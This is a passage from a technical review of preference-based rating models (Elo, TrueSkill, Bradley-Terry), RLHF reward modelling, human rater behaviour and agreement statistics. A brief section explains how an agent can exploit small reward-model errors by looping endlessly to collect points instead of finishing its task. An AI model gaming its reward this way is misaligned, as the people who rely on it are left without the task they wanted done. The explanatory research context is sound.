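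Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from a test version of the video game Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill put the two players in the wrong order before 32.4% of games, and Elo before 33.2%. The gap was much wider when each system predicted the games that the other rated most evenly matched, with TrueSkill wrong in 30.8% of cases and Elo in 40.6%.

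### Choosing a model

The systems differ more in how they handle the data than in their assumptions about noise.

| | Thurstone or Bradley-Terry | Elo | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | All choices together | One choice at a time | One choice at a time |
| Ties | Need an added rule | Half a win each | Draw margin |
| Uncertainty | Calculated after fitting | None | Kept for each agent |
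| Order of the data | No effect | Affects the scores | Affects the scores |
| Next pair | No built-in rule | Closest ratings | Match quality |

The order of the comparisons can change the scores a great deal. Suppose two agents start level, A wins the first ten comparisons, and B wins the next ten. Bradley-Terry rates them equal. Elo, with *K* = 24, puts B about 89 points ahead because its wins came later. TrueSkill has the same weakness when data are scarce. If the losing agent in the worked example wins a rematch, each agent has one win, but the rematch winner is rated about 26.6 and the other about 23.4. After each comparison, TrueSkill keeps only a separate mean and uncertainty for each agent, and discards the information that if one is overrated, the other is probably underrated.

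Favouring recent results makes sense for a chess player who is improving, or for a policy that is still training. Graepel's *TrueSkill Skill Rating System* mentions a later version, TrueSkill Through Time, designed to track changing skill. A finished policy doesn't change, so any effect of the order of the comparisons on its score is an error, and it is safer to fit all the choices together.

A rating's uncertainty is useful only if the final ranking takes it into account. Microsoft's public rankings used *μ* − 3*σ*, a score designed to be cautious, which starts at zero. After one win, an agent with a mean of 29.4 would have a cautious score of 7.9. The 2022 BASALT ranking used the means alone. Milani and colleagues divided these means by the spread among entries but never by less than 1, because a tiny spread would have made noise look like real differences. They plotted the uncertainties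 separately.

Researchers often handle ties with a simple rule. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 8,500 human comparisons of videos of six robot-control policies for *RobotArena ∞*, and left out ties when they fitted a Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues instead counted a tie as half a win for each agent. The two rules can give very different gaps between agents' scores. If A and B tie in 16 of 20 comparisons and A wins three of the other four, leaving out the ties gives A odds of 3 to 1, or a lead of 191 Elo points. Counting them as half-wins gives odds of 11 to 9, or a lead of 35 points. The second figure is more plausible, since raters usually couldn't say which agent was better.

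Hunter describes two models that include ties explicitly, each with an extra parameter *θ* fitted to the data. In Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, much like TrueSkill's draw margin:

P(A beats B) = *p* / (*p* + *θq*), P(B beats A) = *q* / (*q* + *θp*), otherwise a tie

In Davidson's model, from 1970, wins for A, wins for B and ties occur in the ratio *p* : *q* : *θ*√(*pq*).

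Under Davidson's model, discarding ties wastes data but doesn't bias the scores, because the decisive choices still have odds of *p* to *q*. Under Rao and Kupper's, discarding ties exaggerates the gaps between scores. With *θ* = 2 and true strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 60% of comparisons and B wins 14%, so the odds among decisive choices are 4.2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Rao and Kupper's model seems closer to what a rater does when two clips look alike, which is a reason to check how far the scores move before discarding ties.

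A similar extension can correct for raters who favour one side of the screen. Hunter gives a model of home advantage in sport that multiplies the home team's strength by a fitted constant. Treating the left-hand video as the home team would estimate the bias and remove it from the scores, provided the bias is about the same for every pair.

TrueSkill is the only one of these systems with an elaborate rule for choosing the next pair. Its match quality is the chance of a draw relative to the highest possible chance:

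quality = √(2*β*² / *c*²) × exp(−(difference in means)² / (2*c*²))

Two new agents have a quality of 0.447. Two agents whose skills are equal and already known exactly have a quality of 1, but comparing them again would reveal nothing about either. Herbrich and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that evenly matched games are also the most informative, since their outcomes are hardest to predict. Choosing the highest-quality match suits players who want a close game, but a researcher with a limited budget should look for pairs that seem close in skill and whose skills are still uncertain.

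Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule comes closer to this, but they call it a crude approximation, and it made results worse on some tasks.

### When the choices cannot fix the scores

Some sets of results do not determine a single best-fitting set of Bradley-Terry scores, however many choices they contain. For example, two laboratories might each compare their own walking policies thoroughly but never against the other's. Each laboratory's scores would be sound, but nothing would determine how far apart the two sets are. Adding 1,000 Elo points to every score from one laboratory would not change the likelihood.

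An agent that always wins has no finite best score. Suppose a fourth policy, D, beats A 20–0. If D were 400 points above A, the chance of 20 straight wins would be 15%. At 800 points it would be 82%, and at 1,200 points 98%. The likelihood keeps rising as D's score rises. Software may still print a number, but that number depends on when the program stopped. The data do support a lower limit on D's lead, since a lead of less than about 317 points would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

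Hunter states the mathematician Lester Ford's 1957 condition, which rules out both failures. For every way of dividing the agents into two groups, some agent in each group must have beaten some agent in the other. A researcher can check this before fitting a model. If the condition fails, more comparisons between the groups may help, especially between agents of similar quality.

Another remedy is a *prior*, an assumption about the scores made before seeing any data. TrueSkill starts every agent at 25 ± 8.33, so it returns finite scores even for an agent that never loses, but the prior then partly determines how far ahead that agent scores. The result is worse when two groups of agents are never compared with each other, because TrueSkill places both around 25, as if they were equally good on average.

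### From scoring agents to scoring behaviour

Training needs scores for behaviour, but giving each clip its own Bradley-Terry score fails because clips appear in too few comparisons. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for a robotics task involve up to 1,400 clips. A clip that appears only once has either won or lost its only comparison, so it has no finite best-fit score. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly notes that a preference dataset for language models has about as many items as comparisons, whereas chess has far more games than players.

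A reward model solves this by letting clips share information. A neural network takes the observation and action at one step and predicts a reward for it. The clip's score is the sum of these predictions, its predicted partial return. If two clips contain similar steps, their scores are similar too, even if no rater compared them. With *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the two sums, the formula is Bradley-Terry again:

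P(first clip preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

The program fits the network by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

loss = −*m* ln P − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − P)

where *m* is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie. Added up over all comparisons without ties, this is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Minimising it is therefore the same as finding the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, except that the network now has to produce them.

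Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 for the three steps of one clip, and 0, 0.1 and −0.1 for the three steps of another. The sums are 1.1 and 0, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is 75%. The loss is 0.29 if the rater prefers the first clip and 1.39 if the rater prefers the second.

If the network predicts a 0.75 probability that the rater will prefer the first clip, and the rater does, the loss pushes up the predicted reward of each step in that clip by the same amount, proportional to 1 − 0.75, and pushes down each step in the other clip by that amount. The network needs many comparisons to learn which steps mattered, because helpful steps appear more often in preferred clips while irrelevant steps appear equally often in preferred and rejected ones.

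Christiano and colleagues modified this basic method in several ways. To allow for random answers, they changed the predicted chance from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which limits the loss for any one choice to about 3. Otherwise, a careless choice against a clip with a lead of 10 would produce a loss of about 10, and the network might distort many other scores to reduce it. They also held out more than a third of the comparisons from each network, and adjusted the fitting to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. A much larger gap would suggest that the network was memorising individual choices.

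The zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, as it is for agents' scores. If clips are equally long, adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both sums by the same amount and leaves every prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to average zero before training. This is harmless if every run has the same length, but it matters if a run can end early. An agent that collects a positive reward at every step gains by prolonging the run, while one that collects a negative reward gains by ending it. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't show whether the designer wants the agent to prolong the run or end it.

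Adding up rewards also assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. The formula gives a stumble at the start of a clip the same weight as one at the end, but raters might not. They might also judge the quality of the agent's decisions instead of the rewards it collected.

### What the scores take for granted

Even a perfectly executed fit depends on assumptions about raters, and four of them matter most.

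All these models place every item on one scale that all raters share. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the faster gait and 40% always prefer the steadier one. The faster gait wins 60–40, which puts it 70 Elo points ahead. It would get the same lead if every rater had found the two gaits hard to separate, even though no rater here was unsure. Researchers can test whether a single scale fits the choices, but they need to pick the test carefully, because the documentation for a program by Revelle shows that one index of fit can be almost perfect on random data.

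The models also treat choices as independent. Twenty raters who watch the same two recordings provide good evidence about those recordings but much less about the two agents, which might do better or worse in another run. If the choices in the worked example were collected this way, the standard error of 78 points would be too small. The formulas also assume that a rater's impressions of the two clips in a pair are independent. Thurstone noted that a rater in a generous mood may overrate both items, which does little harm to a comparison, but that a good item may also make its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the difference between them. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complex items such as handwriting, and clips of behaviour are probably closer to those than to simple items such as shades of grey.

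Thurstone assumed equal noise only for rough work. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which B beats A in 71% of judgements and C beats B in 71%, yet the true distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, because the noise grows by half at each step. Among agents, a policy that walks well in some runs and falls in others would create this kind of unequal noise.

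Raters also differ in how noisy their judgements are. If careful raters judge most comparisons of A with B and careless ones judge most comparisons of B with C, the estimated gap between A and B will be too large relative to the gap between B and C. Spreading each rater's work evenly over the pairs prevents this. For reward models, Sun suggests learning a second function that estimates how hard each item is to judge, and dividing the difference in scores by that estimate. Standard practice sets this function to 1 for every item.

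The least obvious assumption is that disagreement between raters indicates how far apart two agents are. The models estimate these distances entirely from how often raters contradict one another. If raters all preferred A to B and B to C every time, their choices would give the order of the agents but not the distances between them. More careful raters can therefore provide less information about how much better one agent is than another.

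The fitted gap between two scores can also reflect how visible a difference is rather than how much it matters. If one robot finishes a hand's width ahead of another beside a marked line, every rater sees it and chooses the winner, so the fitted gap is huge. If another robot puts a dangerous strain on its knee and only slightly more than half of the raters notice that something is wrong, the fitted gap is small. This may do little harm in a ranking, because the order can still be right. But an agent in training weighs one reward against another, so it would strain its knee a good deal to gain a little distance.

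Asking people directly is one way round the problem. On Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare online videos to improve recommendations, contributors move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much better one video is, and can rate their confidence from 0 to 3. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, chose comparisons because people use absolute rating scales differently. A slider brings back some of that difficulty, since one person's 80 may be another's 60. But unlike a list of wins and losses, it can record that everyone sees a large difference between two videos.

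## What raters compare: rewards collected or decisions made

The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that raters tend to choose the clip with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. It also assumes that they ignore what happened before the clip and what would happen after it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that raters instead judge how good the agent's decisions are. If so, a model fitted under the usual assumption can learn the wrong reward function even when raters choose carefully.

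### Two rules for the same choice

Both rules use the logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model, but they score the clips differently. Under the *partial return* rule, the score is the partial return, *R*:

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)))

Under the *regret* rule, raters tend to choose the clip with the lower regret, *G*:

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*G*₂ − *G*₁)))

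Regret depends on what the agent could have achieved. Let the *value* of a state, *V*, be the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it always takes the best action. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = *V*(first state) − (partial return + *V*(last state))

The part in brackets is the highest total reward still possible given what the agent did in the clip. If the agent took the best action at every step, its regret is zero. Any worse action makes the regret positive.

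Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −10 for a crash and −1 for a scrape, and the first car can no longer stop. The first clip has a partial return of 0, because the crash hasn't happened yet, and the second has −1. The partial return rule therefore predicts that raters will choose the car that is about to crash 73% of the time.

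The regret rule predicts the opposite. The first car could have avoided any loss, but by the end of the clip it is bound to lose 10 points, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. With a gap of 10, almost every rater should choose the second clip.

The rules also differ when the reward is the same at every step until the task ends, as in chess or a race to a goal. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A robot that takes two steps towards the goal and a robot that takes two steps away both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return rule predicts that raters will choose each equally often. The first robot has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them, so the regret rule predicts that raters will favour the first.

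The two rules agree if the environment is deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The first state then has the same value for both clips and the last state has a value of zero, so only the partial returns can differ. The BASALT comparisons came close to this, since both agents started in the same place and raters saw whole runs. The choice of rule therefore matters most for short clips, which are usually used for training.

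### What perfect answers would leave open

Knox and colleagues call a rule *identifiable* if unlimited choices that follow it, covering every pair of clips of a given length, are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret rule is identifiable. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero only for clips made up entirely of best actions. These clips beat or tie with all others, so together they show the best actions in every state.

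Comparisons based on partial return, the total reward collected, can fail to show which decision is best, even when the rater makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent can play safe and get nothing, or take a risk with even odds of gaining 11 or losing 10. The risk is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the gain is only 9, the risk is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe. The rater gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss, so no number of these answers would show whether to take the risk.

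The regret rule can distinguish the two cases, but the formula above must first account for chance. The regret of an action becomes the value of the current state minus the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action, so good or bad luck in the actual outcome doesn't affect it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (the abbreviation means reinforcement learning from human feedback), treat the simpler formula as a third rule. They reverse its sign and call the result the *change in expected return*:

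change in expected return = (partial return + *V*(last state)) − *V*(first state)

This rule ranks clips exactly as regret does when outcomes don't depend on chance, but when they do, good luck raises the agent's score. The three rules score the gamble as follows.

| Score | Prize | Risk and win | Play safe | Risk and lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 11 | 11 | 0 | −10 |
| Partial return | 9 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
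| Regret (lower is better) | 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in expected return | 11 | 10.5 | −0.5 | −10.5 |
| Change in expected return | 9 | 9 | 0 | −10 |

Which action is best affects the ranking only when raters compare by regret rather than by rewards collected. But to judge regret, a rater has to know the prize and the odds. The rater's choices reveal the best action because the rater has already used that information to work it out.

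Raters' mistakes can make the partial return rule workable, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, so the error rate indicates its size. If the prizes were 1.1 and 0.9, raters who follow the logistic formula would prefer a win to playing safe 75% of the time with the larger prize and 71% with the smaller. A researcher with enough comparisons could tell these apart. With prizes of 11 and 9, raters would choose wrongly only about 2 and 12 times in 100,000, so in practice the two cases would look identical.

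Knox and colleagues found this problem in simulations. They built ten small grids in which some squares gave a reward of 1,000 or -50 with equal probability, and generated 3,000 choices for each grid. Learning from choices that followed regret produced a near-optimal agent in all ten grids, while learning from choices that followed partial return did so in none, even when the choices included random errors. They also object in principle to relying on mistakes, because the method then works only if people err exactly as the formula assumes.

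The partial return rule can also fail without chance events, because short clips don't show how penalties add up. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour. If each step of the detour carries a penalty of 4, the detour's total penalty is smaller, at 8. If each step carries a penalty of 6, the total is larger, at 12. When clips are one step long, a rater who applies the rule without error prefers a step of the detour to the direct exit in both cases. Two-step clips would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for clips of any fixed length.

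The arbitrary zero point of rewards causes a more common problem, whether or not raters make mistakes. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If raters compare total rewards, adding 2 points to every step changes none of the predicted choices between equally long clips, but the robot now earns 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The regret rule predicts different choices for the two rewards, because reaching the goal would be a bad decision if steps earned points.

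Knox and colleagues describe a partial remedy for the partial return rule. They set the reward to zero after a task ends, and include pairs in which one clip ends early. If one robot reaches the goal after one step and another after three, a rater who prefers the quicker robot shows that steps have negative reward. The remedy assumes that raters also place no value on the time after the task ends, but a rater who expects the robot to start another useful job might.

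Raters' choices between very short clips can also fail to show how much later rewards matter. Many training programs multiply later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes them count for less. The discount factor doesn't affect the partial return of a one-step clip, so it can't be inferred from choices between such clips, even though changing it can change the best policy. Researchers who fine-tune language models often use one-step clips because they treat a whole response as a single action.

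### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues used a simple delivery game to test both rules on people. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, losing 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. The researchers designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best route from most positions.

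The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, explained the rewards as sums of money and let them practise. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Of the 143 participants, they excluded 58 for poor scores on a quiz about the game and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

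Since the researchers had written the rewards themselves, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the choices better. They measured prediction error as cross-entropy loss on choices they had not used to set the scale of the rewards. The partial return rule had a loss of 0.62 and the regret rule 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the raters still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the clip.

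Even the regret rule predicts individual choices only weakly, although the researchers knew the true rewards. A loss of 0.57 means that the rule gave the rater's actual choice a probability of about 56% on average (geometric mean), compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. A forecaster who was 74% sure of every choice, and right 74% of the time, would have the same loss. These figures slightly understate how well the rule predicts, because no rule can have a loss below 0.69 on a pair that the rater called equal.

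A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the three parts of regret, reduced the loss to 0.548. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the best-fitting weights were 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first. Regret would give them weights of 1 and −1, and partial return would give both 0. People therefore seem to have considered where the van ended up almost as much as regret requires, but where it started only about half as much. Showing clips with the same starting point avoids this problem, because the first state's value cancels out.

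The result may be weaker elsewhere. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree, so the gap between the rules would probably be smaller for randomly chosen pairs. They also excluded almost two-thirds of the participants, leaving those who understood the game well, as the regret rule requires. Non-expert raters of an unfamiliar robot might rely more on what they see in the clip.

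The choice of rule affected what a program could learn from the preferences. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible, the regret rule produced a policy that scored 0.999 from the first batch of 1,437 choices, while the partial return rule produced one that scored −12.7. The researchers then collected more choices to help the partial return rule, including pairs in which one clip ended early. With all the data, both rules produced near-optimal policies, though regret usually did slightly better. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings, the partial return rule's score fell back to −12.7, as expected from the problem of the arbitrary zero point.

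With smaller sets of choices, the regret rule produced near-optimal policies more often. It also did at least as well as the flexible formula, even though that formula had predicted the choices better. A rule that predicts raters' choices more accurately is therefore not always better for learning a reward.

The regret rule is also harder to use. Calculating regret requires the value of each state, which depends on the reward function the program is learning, so in principle the program has to solve the whole task again whenever its estimate of that function changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing 70 policies in advance and recording which rewarded or penalised events each would lead to. The program could then quickly estimate each policy's return under any new reward function and use the best of them to approximate *V*. This worked for a six-part reward on a small grid, though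 it was slower than the usual method. It would be much harder to do for a large neural network controlling a robot.

### Why the usual formula often works anyway

If people judge decisions, it is surprising that the usual formula has trained so many successful agents. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The program fits a number to each step so that the sums predict the raters' choices. If raters follow regret, the best-fitting number is the regret of the step's action with the sign reversed, which the paper calls the *optimal advantage*, although the program's designers call it a reward.

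In theory, the mistake is harmless. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so the highest possible total is zero, which an agent gets by always taking the best action. The learned advantages also make training easier, because the agent gets immediate feedback on each action. The agent could also skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest learned advantage.

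In practice, the program only approximates these numbers, and small errors can matter a great deal if the agent can repeat a loop of actions. Suppose the best action in each of four states should score 0, but the program gives it 0.05, and the four actions return the agent to its starting point. Each lap earns 0.2 points, so an agent that maximises its total never finishes the task. An agent that picked the highest-scoring action in each state would ignore the total, but it could still choose wrongly if the errors changed which action scored highest. Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated raters who followed the regret rule, so their results show what would happen if people judged that way.

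Under this explanation, a high number from the reward model may mean that a step was a good decision in that environment, not that the designer values what happened. If a door moves to the other side of the room, walking left may stop being a good decision, but the model will still reward it. A policy can therefore perform well in the environment where raters watched it, even though the reward model hasn't captured a goal that would carry over to another.

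### What raters expect to happen next

The regret rule assumes that raters can recognise the best action, but they often can't, especially on tasks that people find difficult. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a mistaken belief about the environment can corrupt the learned reward. In their example, a robot searches a grid for treasure. A rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a clip of the robot moving left. If a program has the correct layout and interprets the rater's choice as if the rater knew it too, it infers that there is a large reward on the left.

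Marklund and Van Roy propose that raters go by the *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = partial return + *V*(last state)

Here *V* is what the rater expects the agent to earn after the clip, whether or not the rater is right. The program learns the rewards and the rater's expectations as two functions. It can separate them because two clips that end in the same state have the same *V*, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. In the treasure example, the program would attribute the rater's choice to a high expectation on the left and learn the correct reward. In chess, it could learn that a rater likes capturing the queen only because this usually helps to win.

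They prove that a reward function recovered this way reflects the rater's real goals, provided the rater's choices meet two conditions. Some reward function must describe what the rater wants over the long run, and the rater must choose between clips by imagining how each would continue under one consistent policy and view of the world. The basic version of the theorem also requires that the point where a clip ends has no permanent effect on that imagined future. A robot that burns out its motors breaks this condition, so the proof doesn't cover some of the mistakes a designer would most want raters to catch.

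Raters also need some idea of how capable the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) compares a short road along a cliff with a longer road away from it. A perfect driver should take the short road. But if raters prefer that road because they assume the agent will drive perfectly, and training produces a good but imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge.

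Under Dandekar and colleagues' *belief-based* rule, raters judge each action by what would follow if the agent then behaved as they expect. Regret is the special case in which raters expect the agent to behave perfectly. In their experiment, priming people to change their beliefs about the agent's ability significantly changed their choices. Two raters who watch the same clips and want the same outcome can therefore disagree because they expect different things of the agent. A researcher who saw only their choices might mistake this disagreement for carelessness or different goals.

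Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally have in mind the best agent that training can actually produce from the available clips. They also calculate how costly a wrong belief could be. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by *δ*, the trained policy's expected total reward falls by at most

*δ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the discount factor. With *γ* = 0.99, an error of 1 point could cost up to 100 points. This is a worst case, and the proof assumes one-step clips, raters who never slip, and a policy that obeys every choice. It also doesn't solve the practical problem, since before training nobody knows how good the agent will become.

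*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes less of raters. It assumes that a rater adds up the rewards in a clip and makes a rough forecast of what the agent will collect if it keeps behaving the same way. The rater can extrapolate from the behaviour on screen without knowing the best possible policy. For example, someone watching a robot approach a goal can expect it to get there even if they don't know the fastest route.

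This seems a plausible description of a non-expert, but Assmus and colleagues assume it rather than derive it from people's choices. If it is accurate, old comparisons would go out of date, because the rater's forecast depends on the policy in the clip. A rater who sees a clumsy robot near a ledge may expect it to fall, but a week later the improved robot would be safe in the same position. Their method collects new comparisons each time it updates the policy that produces the clips. In their formula, the rater's forecast has more weight when the clip is short, and their analysis favours clips of medium length.

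These rules can predict the same choice for many pairs, so choices alone may not show which rule a rater is using. A researcher could ask some raters what they expected to happen after each clip and how capable they thought the agent was. If their answers varied widely, fitting one reward function to all of their choices would be risky.

### Making raters fit the rule

Researchers can also try to change how people choose, so that their choices match the rule the program assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in three ways, mostly with the delivery game. They measured success by the share of choices that the intended rule predicted correctly.

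| Change | Intended rule | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the score on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train raters, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train raters, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train raters, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train raters, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
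| Reword the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reword the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reword the question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, raters saw each clip's partial return or regret next to the video. Nobody told them to use these scores, but many evidently did. The raters' choices produced better reward functions than the control group's choices did. This shows that people's choices are easy to influence, but displaying the scores isn't a practical method, because a researcher who could calculate them would already know the reward function.

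In the second experiment, the researchers used practice pairs and feedback to teach people to calculate one of the scores themselves, with only ten people per group. Both trained groups moved towards the intended rule, but some of the effect may come from the question, which the researchers had also changed. They asked the partial return group which path had "the highest score so far", but asked the control group which path they preferred. The researchers also replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group because of the comprehension checks, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the people who remained may not have been comparable.

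The program didn't always learn better when raters followed the rule more closely. The group trained on partial return followed the rule well, but the program learned poor reward functions from their choices because the clips contained too few early endings to determine the reward's zero point. The results improved when the researchers added 50 simulated answers about pairs in which one clip reached the goal early.

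Training is useful in practice only if it carries over to a task whose rewards the researcher doesn't know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game, then had them judge clips of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. Training on partial return carried over strongly, but training on regret made no difference. The regret rule fit 72.9% of choices in the control group and 72.6% in the trained group.

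The researchers attribute this result to mental fatigue. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return, rating the difficulty 2.4 out of 7 compared with 1.2. They were also less confident that they could work out the score. But 2.4 is still fairly easy, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The control group already followed regret quite closely, which left less room for improvement, and deliberate calculation may have added nothing to people's intuitive judgement.

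Oddly, the regret-trained group's choices produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's. The trained raters may have made as many mistakes, but on less important pairs. With ten people per group, the difference could also be due to chance.

Training can also make raters express a judgement they don't hold. In the delivery game, people rated their agreement with the rule they were taught on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for those trained on partial return and 6.3 for those trained on regret. The first group seems to have learned to compare points, even when they thought the other path was better. Their answers can still be useful if the program interprets them as comparisons of points, but they would mislead a researcher who took them as overall preferences.

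Rewording the question takes much less effort than training raters. In the third experiment, nine people per group compared the same pairs of clips. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" produced no detectable shift towards regret, perhaps because people were already judging decisions.

The researchers then added tunnels to the game that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Asking about decision-making again did not increase the share of choices that fitted regret, which fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this could be chance. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage the change-in-expected-return rule. It had no significant effect on how well that rule fitted, but it significantly improved the fit of the regret rule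 by the researchers' likelihood measure.

The researchers' significance tests count every choice separately, although only nine or ten people made all the choices in each group, so the evidence for the smaller effects is weaker than it looks. The failures are still informative, because the researchers had proposed several wordings and voted for the ones they thought would work best. Anyone who rewords a question to suit a particular rule should first test the new wording on pairs where the rules predict different choices.

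## Measuring agreement and deciding how many comparisons to collect

Two people who watch the same pair of clips often choose differently, and one person may choose differently on a second viewing. Agreement statistics measure how often this happens. They assess reliability, not validity, but researchers still need to know how much raters disagree because noisier answers require more comparisons.

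### From raw agreement to kappa

The simplest statistic is *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. With more raters, a researcher can average it over every pair. *GameGo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six reviewers, who form 15 pairs, to compare computer games written by AI agents. If five reviewers prefer one game and the sixth prefers the other, 10 of the 15 pairs agree, so raw agreement on that comparison is 67%. Even in a 3–3 split, 6 of the 15 pairs agree, which gives 40%.

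Raw agreement is hard to interpret because raters would often agree even if they guessed. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each answered at random but chose each option as often as they actually did. If both choose each option half the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%. Raw agreement of 82.5% then gives a kappa of (0.825 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

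Two raters can agree on 82.5% of pairs and still barely exceed chance. Suppose they compare a trained agent with one that acts at random, and each picks the trained agent 90% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is only 0.03. The raters may be careful, but because nearly every pair had the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence that they can spot the few pairs where the random agent did better.

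Cohen's kappa applies to two raters. *Fleiss' kappa* extends it to larger groups, and calculates chance agreement from everyone's answers pooled together. *Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing answers and can count a disagreement between "left" and "right" as worse than one between "left" and "tie". When every rater answers every question and all disagreements count equally, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

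A researcher can also show a rater the same pair twice. This measures *repeat consistency*, which was 79% to 89% in the study of robot-arm videos by Lyu and colleagues. Comparing it with agreement between raters helps explain why raters disagree. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 14 students compare machine translations, with 100 of the 400 pairs appearing twice. Alpha was 0.24 between students but averaged 0.51 within one student's answers. If the students had only made random slips, the two figures should have been about the same, because a student's second answer would be as noisy as another student's. The gap suggests that students had stable but different standards, though some may have remembered their first answers.

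When Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the less consistent students, alpha rose to 0.39, but only five of the 14 remained. Researchers can instead keep everyone and use a statistical model that gives consistent raters more weight. Another 16 students, who rated single translations from 1 to 5, had an alpha of 0.23, so in this study people did not agree more when comparing than when rating.

### Agreement about agents' work

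Studies from 2026 that asked people to compare AI agents' work found very different levels of agreement. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026), the Video2World paper, asked people which of two simulations rebuilt a filmed scene more faithfully. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), raters compared records of customer-service agents on friendliness, clarity or whether the agent had settled the customer's problem. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026), people checked a sample of the preference labels for records of agents that call software tools.

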